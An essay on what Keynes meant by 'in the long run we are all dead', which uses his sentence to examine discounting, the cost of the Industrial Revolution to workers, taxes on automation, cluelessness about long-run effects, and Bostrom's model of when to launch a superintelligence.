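The amount of cash fell by 14%. If people's habits had stayed the same, prices would have fallen from 150 to 129, but they fell to 100 because people held on to more of their money during the slump. An economist who relied on the long-run rule would have predicted less than half of the fall in prices.

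Keynes's biographer Skidelsky notes in *Niall Ferguson was wrong about Keynes* that the American economist Irving Fisher had said much the same in 1911, writing that the rule fails in "transition periods" between one price level and another. If the money supply shrinks, firms cut output and jobs first, and prices adjust later. Keynes was objecting to economists who predict where an economy will settle and ignore what happens to people before it gets there. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, compares them to a dentist who tells a patient that the pain will stop once the tooth has died and dropped out.

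### Did Keynes care about posterity?

Many people have read the sentence as indifference to future generations. The economist Friedrich Hayek took it to mean that short-run considerations alone should decide policy. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb connected it with Keynes's homosexuality and with the Bloomsbury Group, his circle of writers and artists, who in her view cared mostly about immediate satisfactions. In 2013, the historian Niall Ferguson suggested that Keynes didn't care about the future because he was gay and childless. He soon apologised and called the remark stupid.

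The economist Brad DeLong replies in Equitable Growth's *A note on Niall Ferguson* that the sentence has nothing to do with how much the future matters. He thinks Keynes wrote it to wake up readers in the middle of a technical passage. DeLong also finds that Himmelfarb cut a quotation short. In 1919, Keynes compared nineteenth-century savings to a cake that nobody was ever to eat. Himmelfarb presents this as ridicule, but Keynes went on to say that society was working for "the future security and improvement of the race".

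The wording of the 1923 passage supports DeLong. Eich points out in *Are we all dead in the long run?* that Keynes criticised "*this* long run", meaning the equilibrium in the theory he was discussing. In 1942, when he was thinking about Britain's postwar rebuilding, Keynes wrote that "in the long run almost anything is possible" and asked for plans that were "big, significant, but not hasty". Eich concludes in *Expedience and experimentation* (2024) that Keynes rejected only an empty idea of the future, which people use as an excuse for putting things off.

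Adam Tooze reads the tradition Keynes founded in a similar way. Reviewing a book by Geoff Mann for the London Review of Books, he says that Keynesians accept that many long-run predictions may come true, but deny that these predictions give simple rules for acting now. He also sees a danger in this attitude, because short runs add up to the long run and a government that only responds to the latest crisis may end up with no long-term goal.

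Skidelsky's view is more mixed. In his biography he had written of Keynes's "indifference to the long run", and in 2013 he still thought Ferguson was right that Keynes discounted the future, though he said Keynes did so because of uncertainty. In a 1904 essay on the politician Edmund Burke, Keynes had argued that it is seldom right to give up a present benefit "for a doubtful advantage in the future". DeLong therefore seems right about the sentence, but Keynes was generally reluctant to make people suffer now for distant goals.

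Lunn (2017), in *Let Us Eat and Drink, for Tomorrow We Die*, thinks this reluctance went too far. He accepts that the sentence makes sense in a discussion of money, but says its wording implies that the long run doesn't matter, and that Keynes may have intended this. As a student, Keynes had learned from the philosopher G. E. Moore that the most valuable things are friendship and the enjoyment of beauty, which Lunn contrasts with the Victorian duty to save. Keynes later argued that a country could make itself poorer by trying to save more. Lunn blames the same attitude for decades of growing American government debt.

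The debt is better evidence about later politicians than about Keynes. Someone can also love beauty and still want future people to enjoy it. Lunn concedes that there is probably no clear theoretical link between smoothing out recessions and slower long-run growth. He argues more convincingly that governments can focus so much on the present crisis that they neglect easily foreseen problems, such as the rising cost of pensions.

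Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which both sides can quote, is strong evidence that he thought the long run mattered. As the Great Depression was beginning, he predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. People might then work only fifteen hours a week, and their main problem would be how to live well. Bibow finds that these countries are on course to meet his growth forecast.

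But Keynes also makes fun of people who live only for the future. Such a man doesn't love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. Keynes repeats a scene from Lewis Carroll in which a tailor asks a professor to pay his bill. The professor offers to double the debt if the tailor will wait another year, and the tailor agrees, as he does every year, so he will never get his money.

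Keynes thought people would have to keep saving, and go on valuing "avarice and usury and precaution", for at least another century, until they had escaped from poverty. His joke is about people who keep postponing enjoyment when they no longer have a reason to. Longtermists can accept his point, since a better future has no value unless someone eventually gets to enjoy it. But it is a fair warning to anyone who plans for each generation to make sacrifices for the next.

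### Four claims in one slogan

Whatever Keynes meant, people now use his sentence to express at least four different claims:

- Welfare counts for less the later it comes.
- Nobody can foresee the far future well enough to act on it.
- Only people alive now count.
- Losses during a transition are real, and later gains don't cancel them.

A person can accept any one of these without the others. Someone who cares as much about the year 3000 as about next year can still object to ruining today's weavers or typists. Keynes held versions of the claims about foresight and losses. In his essay on Burke, he wrote that a new state of affairs must be "sufficiently better to make up for the evils of the transition". According to Eich, his caution didn't come from a belief that future generations matter less morally.

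The claims about foresight and about existing people are harder to assess than the other two, which can have opposite implications for how fast a transition should be.

### Does welfare count for less because it comes later?

Economists discount the future for two main reasons, which people often confuse. One is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. The other is pure time preference. A standard formula combines them:

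discount rate = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 3% even when ρ is zero. A government can therefore discount money at 3% without treating anybody's welfare as less important.

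Using 3% for ρ is very different. A benefit t years from now then counts for 1/(1 + ρ)<sup>t</sup> of the same benefit today:

| Years until the benefit | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 23% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 7 trillion |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, saving one life now would be better than saving two million lives in 500 years. At 0.1%, saving two lives in 500 years would be better than saving one now.

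Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and friend of Keynes, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which Keynes published in the journal he edited. Ramsey blamed it on a weak imagination. We find it hard to picture distant pleasures and pains, but that doesn't make them smaller for the people who will feel them.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it. He also argues that each of the usual reasons for discounting supports discounting for something other than time. If predictions are less reliable further into the future, we should give less weight to unlikely effects. If our descendants will be richer, we should give less weight to benefits for rich people. Neither is a reason to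 discount every later event by the same percentage each year. For example, buried nuclear waste might be almost certain to leak in 500 years, and it could kill people who are no richer than we are.

Parfit and Cowen later gave a more vivid example, in which someone learns at 21 that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert one evening. With a positive rate of pure time preference and enough time between them, the dessert could count for more than the life.

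Many economists reply that a discount rate should reflect how people behave. People save less than they would if they were completely patient, and lenders expect interest. William Nordhaus used this argument in 2007 against Nicholas Stern's climate review, which had set ρ at 0.1% to allow only for the chance of extinction. Nordhaus thought that this rate was inconsistent with market returns and that advisers shouldn't replace the public's preferences with their own.

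A calculation shows how much a low rate can demand. In a very simple economy, where capital always earns a return R, the best share of income to save is

(R − ρ) / (γ × R)

If R is 4%, γ is 1 and ρ is 0.1%, the answer is 97.5%, a problem the economist Partha Dasgupta raised for Stern's figures. If ρ is 3%, the answer is 25%, which is much closer to what people really save. Ramsey had admitted that his own theory also required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. A society that followed it could keep putting off consumption, as the tailor keeps putting off his payment.

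This is a serious problem for a simple theory of saving, but it doesn't justify pure time preference. The best share depends just as much on γ, and falls to about 33% when γ is 3 and ρ is still 0.1%. If we worry that the present generation would have to give up too much, it is more honest to limit how much any generation must sacrifice than to pretend that later deaths matter less. Parfit makes this point too.

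Pure time preference may describe how people behave, but the moral case for it is weak, and observed behaviour is also the wrong kind of evidence to support it. A person who spends money today instead of saving it for old age is making a choice about their own life, which doesn't entitle them to ignore harm to a stranger. And people who will live in 500 years can't influence today's interest rates.

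Pure time preference also doesn't consistently favour a fast transition, though it does favour speed over waiting for greater safety. By the break-even formula for delay, at a rate of 3% a year, a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival is worth waiting only about four months. But suppose a transition makes people worse off by one unit a year for 30 years, and then better off by two units a year forever. That transition is worthwhile without pure time preference, but it isn't worth starting if the rate is above about 3.7%.

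### Who pays for a transition?

Workers gained little for a long period during the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compares British output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for prices). He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
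|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If wages had kept pace with output from the start, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840. Allen attributes the lag to the new machinery, which required a great deal of capital, most of it saved from profits. The share of income going to profits rose until enough capital had accumulated, and then wages started to catch up. Sixty years is longer than most working lives, so Keynes's sentence was literally true of many of these workers, who died before wages caught up.

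Averages also don't show how badly some workers did. Weavers who worked at home on handlooms had earned good money around 1800, but within a few decades their weekly earnings had fallen by more than half, and the higher wages their great-grandchildren earned came too late to help them.

Economic historians disagree about the wage figures, and in Gregory Clark's estimates wages start rising sooner. England's population roughly doubled during the pause, so without the new factories wages might have fallen. Allen's figures are good evidence that the benefits of a transition can take generations to reach workers, but they don't show that a slower transition would have helped.

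Whether later gains can make up for such losses is also a moral question. A utilitarian can say they do if total welfare ends up higher, no matter who receives the gains. Others think that people who lose have a complaint unless somebody compensates them. But even a utilitarian should prefer a slower transition if it would bring nearly the same later gains with much smaller losses on the way.

### Can slower automation help displaced workers?

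Keynes thought Britain in 1930 was suffering from "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes". People were finding ways to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it, and he called the result "technological unemployment". He also called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", which sounds rather like what the economists he criticised in 1923 had been saying. How much this comforts workers depends on how long the phase lasts.

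Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study routine jobs in the United States, which machines can do more easily than other work. In their model, a new technology lowers wages in some jobs and raises them in the rest. Everyone is better off in the long run, but workers in the threatened jobs can move to others only slowly. The evidence on wages implies that about 2.7% of them move each year, so it takes about 26 years for half of them to leave. The incomes of those who held such jobs in 1985 fell by 12% by 2000, and in the model they recover only by 2025.

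Lehr and Restrepo then ask whether a government should temporarily tax the new technology. The best tax rate in any year is

τ = sum over all groups of workers of (W / M) × (χ − 1) × ε

W is the group's total wages and M is total spending on the new technology. χ is how much good an extra dollar does for the group compared with the average person, and ε is the percentage by which the group's wages fall if use of the technology rises by 1%. Suppose that the total wages of workers in threatened jobs are twice what firms spend on the technology, that an extra dollar does 10% more good for these workers than for the average person, and that ε is 0.3. The effect on these workers then adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, to the tax. As they move to other jobs, W shrinks, and the tax eventually falls to zero.

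For routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, then fallen gradually. The technology reduced these workers' lifetime welfare by 1% to 3%, a loss the tax would have prevented, and they might even have gained up to 1%. The same approach suggests that Colombia opened its markets too quickly when it cut tariffs sharply over two years from 1990. The best policy would have kept a quarter of the original tariffs in place in 2000. The rapid cut would have been right only if workers could change jobs at about 20% a year, but the estimated rate was 3%.

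These results support slower adoption of technology, but not slower invention. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower technological progress in the American case, even without a tax on automation. A small tax discourages only the use of machines that barely save money, so society loses very little. Slower invention makes every machine more expensive, including the most useful ones, and raises no revenue for the government to share out. With the best tax in place, faster progress is always an improvement in their model.

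One objection is that governments should let firms automate freely and compensate the people who lose. Lehr and Restrepo agree that this would work perfectly if a government could identify those people, but it usually can't. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, yet for each dollar of income workers lost to trade, its payments rose by less than a cent. A tax can also give people less reason to leave a declining job, in which case the government should phase the tax out sooner. Lehr and Restrepo's model, like Acemoglu and Lensman's, assumes that the pace at which machines improve doesn't depend on how many firms buy them, so it may understate the harm a tax would do.

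Beraja and Zorzi (2022) find in *Inefficient Automation* that a government should slow automation even if it has no preference for redistribution. Displaced workers need time to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on until they do. Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms ignore how automation lowers these workers' incomes early in the transition, when they most need money.

To see why this is inefficient, suppose automating a factory reduces total income by $100 this year and raises it by $110 next year. A firm that can borrow at 4% goes ahead, because $110 next year is worth about $106 to it now. But a displaced worker who has used up her savings might be willing to pay 15% interest on a loan that no bank will give her. At that rate, $110 next year is worth only about $96 to her now, so she would be better off if the firm waited. She may care about next year as much as this one, but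 she can't borrow against her future income to pay this year's rent.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, firms automate considerably faster than is best, and slowing automation down raises welfare by 4%. The gains are still important when the government also provides generous social insurance. Beraja and Zorzi disagree with Lehr and Restrepo about how much of the problem is inefficiency and how much is unfairness, but both papers find that adoption can be too fast even when the technology is good for society.

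Someone who cares mainly about the present can therefore have good reasons to want a slower transition, at least when the technology replaces workers. The same person might want a new medicine immediately, because a delay would hurt the people they are worried about. We can't infer the right pace from Keynes's sentence, and a government could reasonably tax automated offices while speeding up drug trials.

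Both models rely on evidence from fairly gradual changes, though. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, fewer than a quarter of the workers in threatened jobs would have moved to other work by the end of that decade, at the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimate. That seems to strengthen the case for gradual adoption. But Lehr and Restrepo's model assumes there are better jobs to move to. If AI could do most of those as well, extra time to find new work would help much less than a secure income.

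## Can we foresee long-run effects well enough to act on them?

As a student at Cambridge, long before he wrote about money, Keynes disagreed with Moore about how much we need to know about the future before we can judge an action.

### Moore and Keynes on remote effects

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, held that the right action is the one with the best total consequences, however far into the future they extend, and nobody can work these out. He thought that even to call one action probably better than another, we need some reason to believe that remote effects won't reverse the difference we can foresee. He suggested that an action's effects spread out and fade, but didn't claim to have proved it. He advised following rules that are generally useful and that most people already keep, since a person who thinks their own case is an exception is probably wrong.

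That advice is little help in choosing the pace of a transition. People have tested rules against lying and theft in countless cases, but there have been few great technological transitions, and no custom has developed about how fast to go through one.

Keynes thought Moore was asking for too much. According to the blog post *Moggridge on Keynes's Theory of Probability* (2013), his work on probability began as an attempt to refute one of Moore's ideas, and he first discussed the subject in January 1904, in a paper he read to the Apostles, a Cambridge society. He replied to Moore in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) with the principle of indifference, which is that we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no more reason to expect one than another. If one action does more good in the near future and we can't tell which has the better remote effects, those effects are equally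 likely to favour either action, so the one with the better near effects is probably better overall. We can therefore judge actions for ourselves instead of relying on rules.

In his 1904 essay on Burke, Keynes says that "our powers of prediction are slight, our command over results infinitesimal", and that our main concern should be the happiness of our contemporaries. Harper's reprinted the passage in *Keynes and Burke on the Unpredictability of War* (2007).

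Both arguments support judging by near effects, but the principle of indifference deals with effects we know nothing about. The essay on Burke is about politicians who claim to know something, for instance that a war will lead to a better society. If there is some reason to expect that benefit, the principle of indifference does not justify ignoring it.

Keynes therefore needed another reason for caution, and he found it in moral risk. Lunn reports that Keynes thought it more rational to aim for a smaller good that we will probably achieve than for a larger one that we probably won't. A 90% chance of 10 units of good and a 10% chance of 90 units both have an expected value of 9. In the *Treatise*, Keynes suggests multiplying a good by p / (2 − p), instead of by its probability p, when the evidence is complete. The safer option is then worth 8.2 and the riskier one 4.7. The multiplier is smaller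 still when the evidence is incomplete.

This makes his views consistent, but it gives up expected value, which the long-run-consequences argument relies on. It is also weaker than his essay's claim that "we can never know enough to make the chance worth taking", because by his own rule a 10% chance of 200 units is worth 10.5, more than the safer option. His caution, like his remark about the long run, doesn't favour a particular pace.

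### When unknown effects cancel out

James Lenman revived Moore's worry in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). If the unforeseeable effects of our actions are much larger than the foreseeable ones, we seem to have no idea which actions are best. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a German priest's story about his predecessor, who said he had once saved a boy called Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

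Ordinary actions can have enormous effects too, as Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds will almost certainly change which child it is. Everything that child and their descendants do then follows partly from your decision. So Moore was wrong to suggest that effects fade.

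An action's long-run effects don't cancel out in reality. Suppose an action has a million independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their total will differ from zero by about 800 on average, which is far more than the value of helping someone across a road.

But they do cancel out in expectation. Helping the woman could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but it is just as plausible that walking past her would. Every such story has an equally probable counterpart for the other choice, so these effects add nothing to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Her answer is much like the one Keynes gave Moore.

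Lenman rejects the principle of indifference because it can contradict itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle seems to give a probability of one half that it is red, since it is either red or not. But if you list ten possible colours, it seems to give one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors use something like it whenever they interpret a medical trial by starting from neutral assumptions, and she thinks the mirror-image stories are an equally clear case. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between harmless and harmful cases doesn't hold. For trivial actions, though, her reply seems right, since it is hard to see what could make one story more plausible than its mirror image.

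### When they don't cancel out

Greaves thinks a problem she calls complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when we have some reasons to expect one action to have much better long-run effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives might increase the population, or it might not, because parents who expect their children to survive often have fewer. Mogensen finds that studies disagree about which effect is larger. A bigger population might produce more inventions, but it might also damage the environment, and either could slightly change the risk of extinction. On some estimates of the size of the future, a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in that risk would matter more than saving all those children.

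The pace of a technological transition raises the same problem. A one-year delay would give researchers more time to find faults and governments more time to agree on rules, but it would also prolong existing dangers and could let less careful developers catch up.

The story about the dictator is just as plausible if we swap "delay" and "no delay", but these reasons can't be reversed in that way. For example, the claim that a delay gives researchers longer to find faults would become the absurd claim that *not* delaying gives them longer. Each reason describes a real tendency, and we have no reason to expect these tendencies to be equally strong, so having good reasons on both sides doesn't mean that the chances are even.

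### A delay with no verdict

Suppose that the best evidence we can get leaves these ranges for the effect of a one-year delay, in percentage points of survival:

| Effect | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| More time for safety work | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Another year of existing dangers | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Less careful developers catch up | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−0.5** | **+1.0** |

If humanity survives, suppose that the future will be worth a million years at the present rate. Each percentage point of survival is then worth 10,000 years, while the delay itself costs about one year. To calculate the delay's expected value, we have to decide how probable each figure in the range is:

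| How someone weighs the range | Expected change in survival | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the lowest figure | −0.5 points | −5,000 years |
| Thinks harm is twice as likely as benefit | 0 | −1 year |
| Gives every figure equal weight | +0.25 points | +2,500 years |
| Certain of the highest figure | +1 point | +10,000 years |

(In the row where harm is twice as likely, the person spreads the probability evenly within the harmful figures and within the beneficial ones.)

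As with the book's colour, there is more than one neutral way to assign probabilities. Instead of using equal weights, someone could give harm and benefit equal chances and spread the probability evenly within each. The expected gain would then be 0.125 points, half as much.

Here we are uncertain whether the effect is good or bad, so a longer future doesn't help us decide whether to act, because it multiplies the possible loss as much as the possible gain. In Tarsney's model, the uncertainty is about how long an effect lasts, and it ends up favouring action for the long run.

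Greaves and Mogensen suggest that when the evidence is this unclear, a reasonable person has more than one set of probabilities, with one for each way of weighing the evidence that they can't rule out. Keynes took a similar view in his *Treatise*, where many probabilities have no exact number. The economist Carlo Zappia argues that we can treat these probabilities as intervals.

Mogensen then considers the maximality rule, which forbids an action only if some alternative has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities in the range. In the example, this rule permits both delaying and not delaying. It also permits some foolish combinations, such as a government paying for a delay this year and then paying to make up the lost time next year, when it would have done better to do neither.

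Choosing the action with the best worst case would at least give an answer. If the chance of survival is known to be 80% without a delay, it is between 79.5% and 81% with one, so under this rule we would reject the delay. But that result depends on assuming that we know the chance of survival without a delay. If we instead knew that the chance of survival with a delay was 80%, the chance without one would be between 79% and 80.5%, and under the same rule we would choose the delay. Mogensen also objects that we aren't rationally required always to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were true.

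He admits that he can't prove the range must be wide enough to prevent a verdict, and that his argument rests largely on intuition. Greaves and MacAskill don't think any plausible range would overturn the case for strong longtermism, but Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, call this unjustified confidence. They accept that we may know extinction would be bad, but point out that we may not know which actions prevent it. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon.

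Neither side is right about every case, because we may be clueless about a general slowdown and still have good reason to pause for a specific repair. Suppose tests have found a particular fault in a dangerous system, and a year's work on it would add between 1 and 2 percentage points to the chance of survival. With the other figures unchanged, the delay adds a net 0.4 to 1.9 points, so it improves the chance of survival however we weigh the evidence.

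### Using a best guess anyway

We can't avoid choosing a pace, because doing nothing is also a choice. A sceptic about cluelessness can therefore argue that we should adopt the most reasonable probabilities we can and maximise expected value. Greaves takes this reply seriously, noting that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and that we would think it unhealthy if it always paralysed them.

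*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) suggests that our probabilities may be fragile instead of vague, which would make this more plausible. A person can have a best guess and still expect a little more evidence to change it a great deal.

When a guess is fragile, there is good reason to do more research. In the example, someone who gives every figure equal weight thinks delay has a two-thirds chance of helping, by 0.5 points on average, and a one-third chance of doing harm, by 0.25 points on average. If they could find out whether delay would help before deciding, they would delay only when it did. Their expected gain would rise from 0.25 points to 0.33, a difference worth about 830 years of the future.

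Using a best guess is reasonable when we have to act, but it weakens what we can claim for the result. Two officials with the same evidence could settle on +0.25 and −0.1, and the evidence would not show that either had made a mistake. The official who supports the delay could say that the delay seemed best to them, but not that the long-run effects clearly require it.

### Keeping options open

Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open for later, can be a good reason to wait, but when we don't know which pace is better, we are also unsure about the effects of waiting. Someone who recommends a delay for this reason has to assume that the dangers of waiting are smaller than the value of what we would learn.

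Preparing for a pause without starting one is safer, for example by agreeing in advance how inspectors would check data centres. This leaves both choices available and takes little time. But even preparations can have remote effects that are hard to judge, such as convincing a rival government to hurry.

### Setting aside what we can't judge

Kollin and colleagues propose a more radical response. They think we should "bracket" the effects we are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. They illustrate this with a choice between two donations, one for bednets and one for the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children:

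| Who benefits | Bednets | Make-A-Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child who wants a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future people, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Future people, if resources don't run out | 50 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30% with Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% with bednets. The expected value is therefore 6 for Make-A-Wish and between −60 and 15 for bednets, so we can't rank the two donations by ordinary expected value. If we set aside future people, because we can't tell which donation is better for them, bednets are better by 10 to 1.

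The simplest version of the theory, bottom-up bracketing, removes each person for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the results for everyone else. This can lead to bad choices. Suppose that policy A gives Ann 1 unit of good for certain, and also gives 10 units to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event whose probability nobody knows. Policy B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing from A. Whatever happens, B produces 20 units in total and A produces 11. But we can't tell which policy is better for Bob or for Carol, so bottom-up bracketing removes both of them and favors A because A is better for Ann.

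Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. We know that B is better for Ann, Bob and Carol taken together, so this version gives the correct answer, B.

Both versions can still rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking might make a series of trades that left them worse off than when they started. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out plans that include a choice that ordinary expected value clearly rejects. They admit that their theory may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information, even when that seems obviously worthwhile. One commenter in the forum discussion *Bracketing cluelessness* notes that the value of information can itself be bracketed away.

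A deeper objection is that an unknown effect isn't the same as no effect. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that if the reasons about future people don't balance exactly, a small reason about someone else can't simply decide what we should do. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a view of how reasons combine that they reject. The reply is fair, but their own view then rests mainly on the intuition that we should save the child.

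Even so, bracketing seems the most defensible way to focus on the present. It treats later people as no less important than present people, whereas pure time preference gives them less weight. It would count the future victims of Parfit's buried nuclear waste in full, but it can leave out an effect on next year's election if we can't judge that effect. It favours the near future only because we usually know more about near-term effects.

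### Do present-focused acts escape the problem?

Someone who gives up on trying to improve the long run and buys bednets still affects it. If we count all consequences, they have no better grounds for claiming to know that they are improving the world than someone who tries to prevent extinction. Bracketing the effects they can't assess lets them say that they chose well on the reasons they can assess, but not that the total result will probably be better.

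It also works less well for the pace of a transition than for bednets. Bednets hardly change anyone's chance of dying in a global catastrophe in their own lifetime. If they changed each person's chance by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, that would amount to less than a billionth of one life among the eight billion people alive now. The unclear effects of bednets therefore fall almost entirely on future people, and if we set those people aside, the answer for people alive now is still clear.

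A catastrophe during a transition, by contrast, could kill people alive today. In the example, a one-year delay changes the chance of survival by between −0.5 and +1 percentage points. For eight billion people, that is between 40 million more expected deaths and 80 million fewer. If the delay also made a new treatment arrive too late for 10 million patients, the total effect on people now alive would be between 50 million expected lives lost and 70 million saved. We are therefore as clueless about how the delay would affect the present generation as a whole as we are about how it would affect the future.

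Bracketing might still give an answer, because the delay is clearly bad for the 10 million patients. They would die because of it, and it would improve their chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most one percentage point. We can't tell whether the delay is good or bad for everyone else. If we compare the options person by person, both versions of bracketing therefore favour speed. The choice would then depend on the interests of about one person in 800, even though it could determine whether everyone lives.

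Kollin and colleagues also allow us to compare regions of space and time instead of people. If we treat the whole world in the coming decades as one region, the patients' losses are combined with the unclear effects on everyone else, and bracketing gives no answer. The choice between people and regions here determines whether the theory favors speed or gives no recommendation.

Many present-focused policies don't depend on this choice, because they don't change the pace of the transition. A government that pays displaced weavers or typists a decent income can be fairly sure of helping them, even if it doesn't know how another year's delay would affect the chance of survival.

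## If only people alive now count, should the transition be fast?

People who are already old or ill may die before a slow transition benefits them. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that this gives utilitarians with a person-affecting view a reason to hurry that other utilitarians don't have.

He reasoned that if nobody then alive would live long enough to share in the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. He put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that technology would stop ageing in time for some of those people, who might then live for billions of years. To benefit, they would have to avoid extinction and not die of old age before the technology arrived. A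 utilitarian who counts only existing people should therefore weigh speed against safety.

In 2003, he gave no figures for this trade-off. He gives them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for the case of a superintelligence that could cure ageing but might also kill everyone.

### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Bostrom assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. They could then expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

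(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the limit would be 67%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it can't show when to launch. A 50% risk passes the test even if another year of research would remove most of the danger.

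### How long to wait

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year while they wait, and that the risk from superintelligence falls by a fixed percentage each year. People then maximise their life expectancy by launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

R = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. This is nearly Binder's rule, but it uses ordinary mortality instead of a 0.1% hazard of extinction. That change reduces the 30-year wait in the earlier example to zero.

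| Risk now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| **Highest acceptable risk** | **69%** | **32%** | **19%** | **3%** |

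Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. Launching now gives people a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting nine years raises it to 774. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to 4%, but about 71% of the people alive now would have died by then, so life expectancy would be only 414 years.

In this model, the speed of safety research matters much more than the choice of date. If researchers could make the risk fall by 50% a year instead of 5%, life expectancy would be about 1,230 years. Someone who accepts the model therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research, even if they care only about people alive now.

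The model also seems to overstate the harm of a short delay. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. The model uses a death rate of 2.5%. People have an average of 40 years left, but fewer than one in 40 will die next year, because most deaths will come later, when today's young people are old. With a death rate of 0.8%, people facing a risk that falls by 5% a year should launch now only if the risk is below about 12%, instead of 32%. The limit would rise as they aged, but the best waits would still be longer than those in the table.

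### What moves the date

Pure time preference has opposite effects depending on how good life would be after a successful launch. These are the best waits for a risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year:

| Life after success | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 8.8 years | 15 years |
| Twice as good | 8.5 years | 6 years |
| Ten times as good | 8.3 years | 5 months |

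If life would be no better, only longer, discounting is a reason to wait. It shrinks the value of the extra centuries much more than the value of the next few decades, which people would lose in a catastrophe. If life would be much better, impatient people want the improvement soon. But even if life after success were infinitely good, people in this example should launch immediately only if the risk were below 52%. At higher risks, waiting would give them a better chance of reaching that life.

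People may also value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Bostrom allows for this by raising the total amount of life to a power, usually 0.74, a figure based on studies of health choices. A life twice as long is then worth only 1.67 times as much. Someone with this preference would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them now. If life after success is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, the best wait rises from about six years to nine.

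Giving priority to the worse off usually shortens the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and less time left. In the example without discounting, someone with ten years to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. A single best date for everyone is therefore a compromise between these interests.

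The priority argument would favour delay if a life were already complete at about 70 years and further years added little, because the young would then have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at that age because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value a 900th year.

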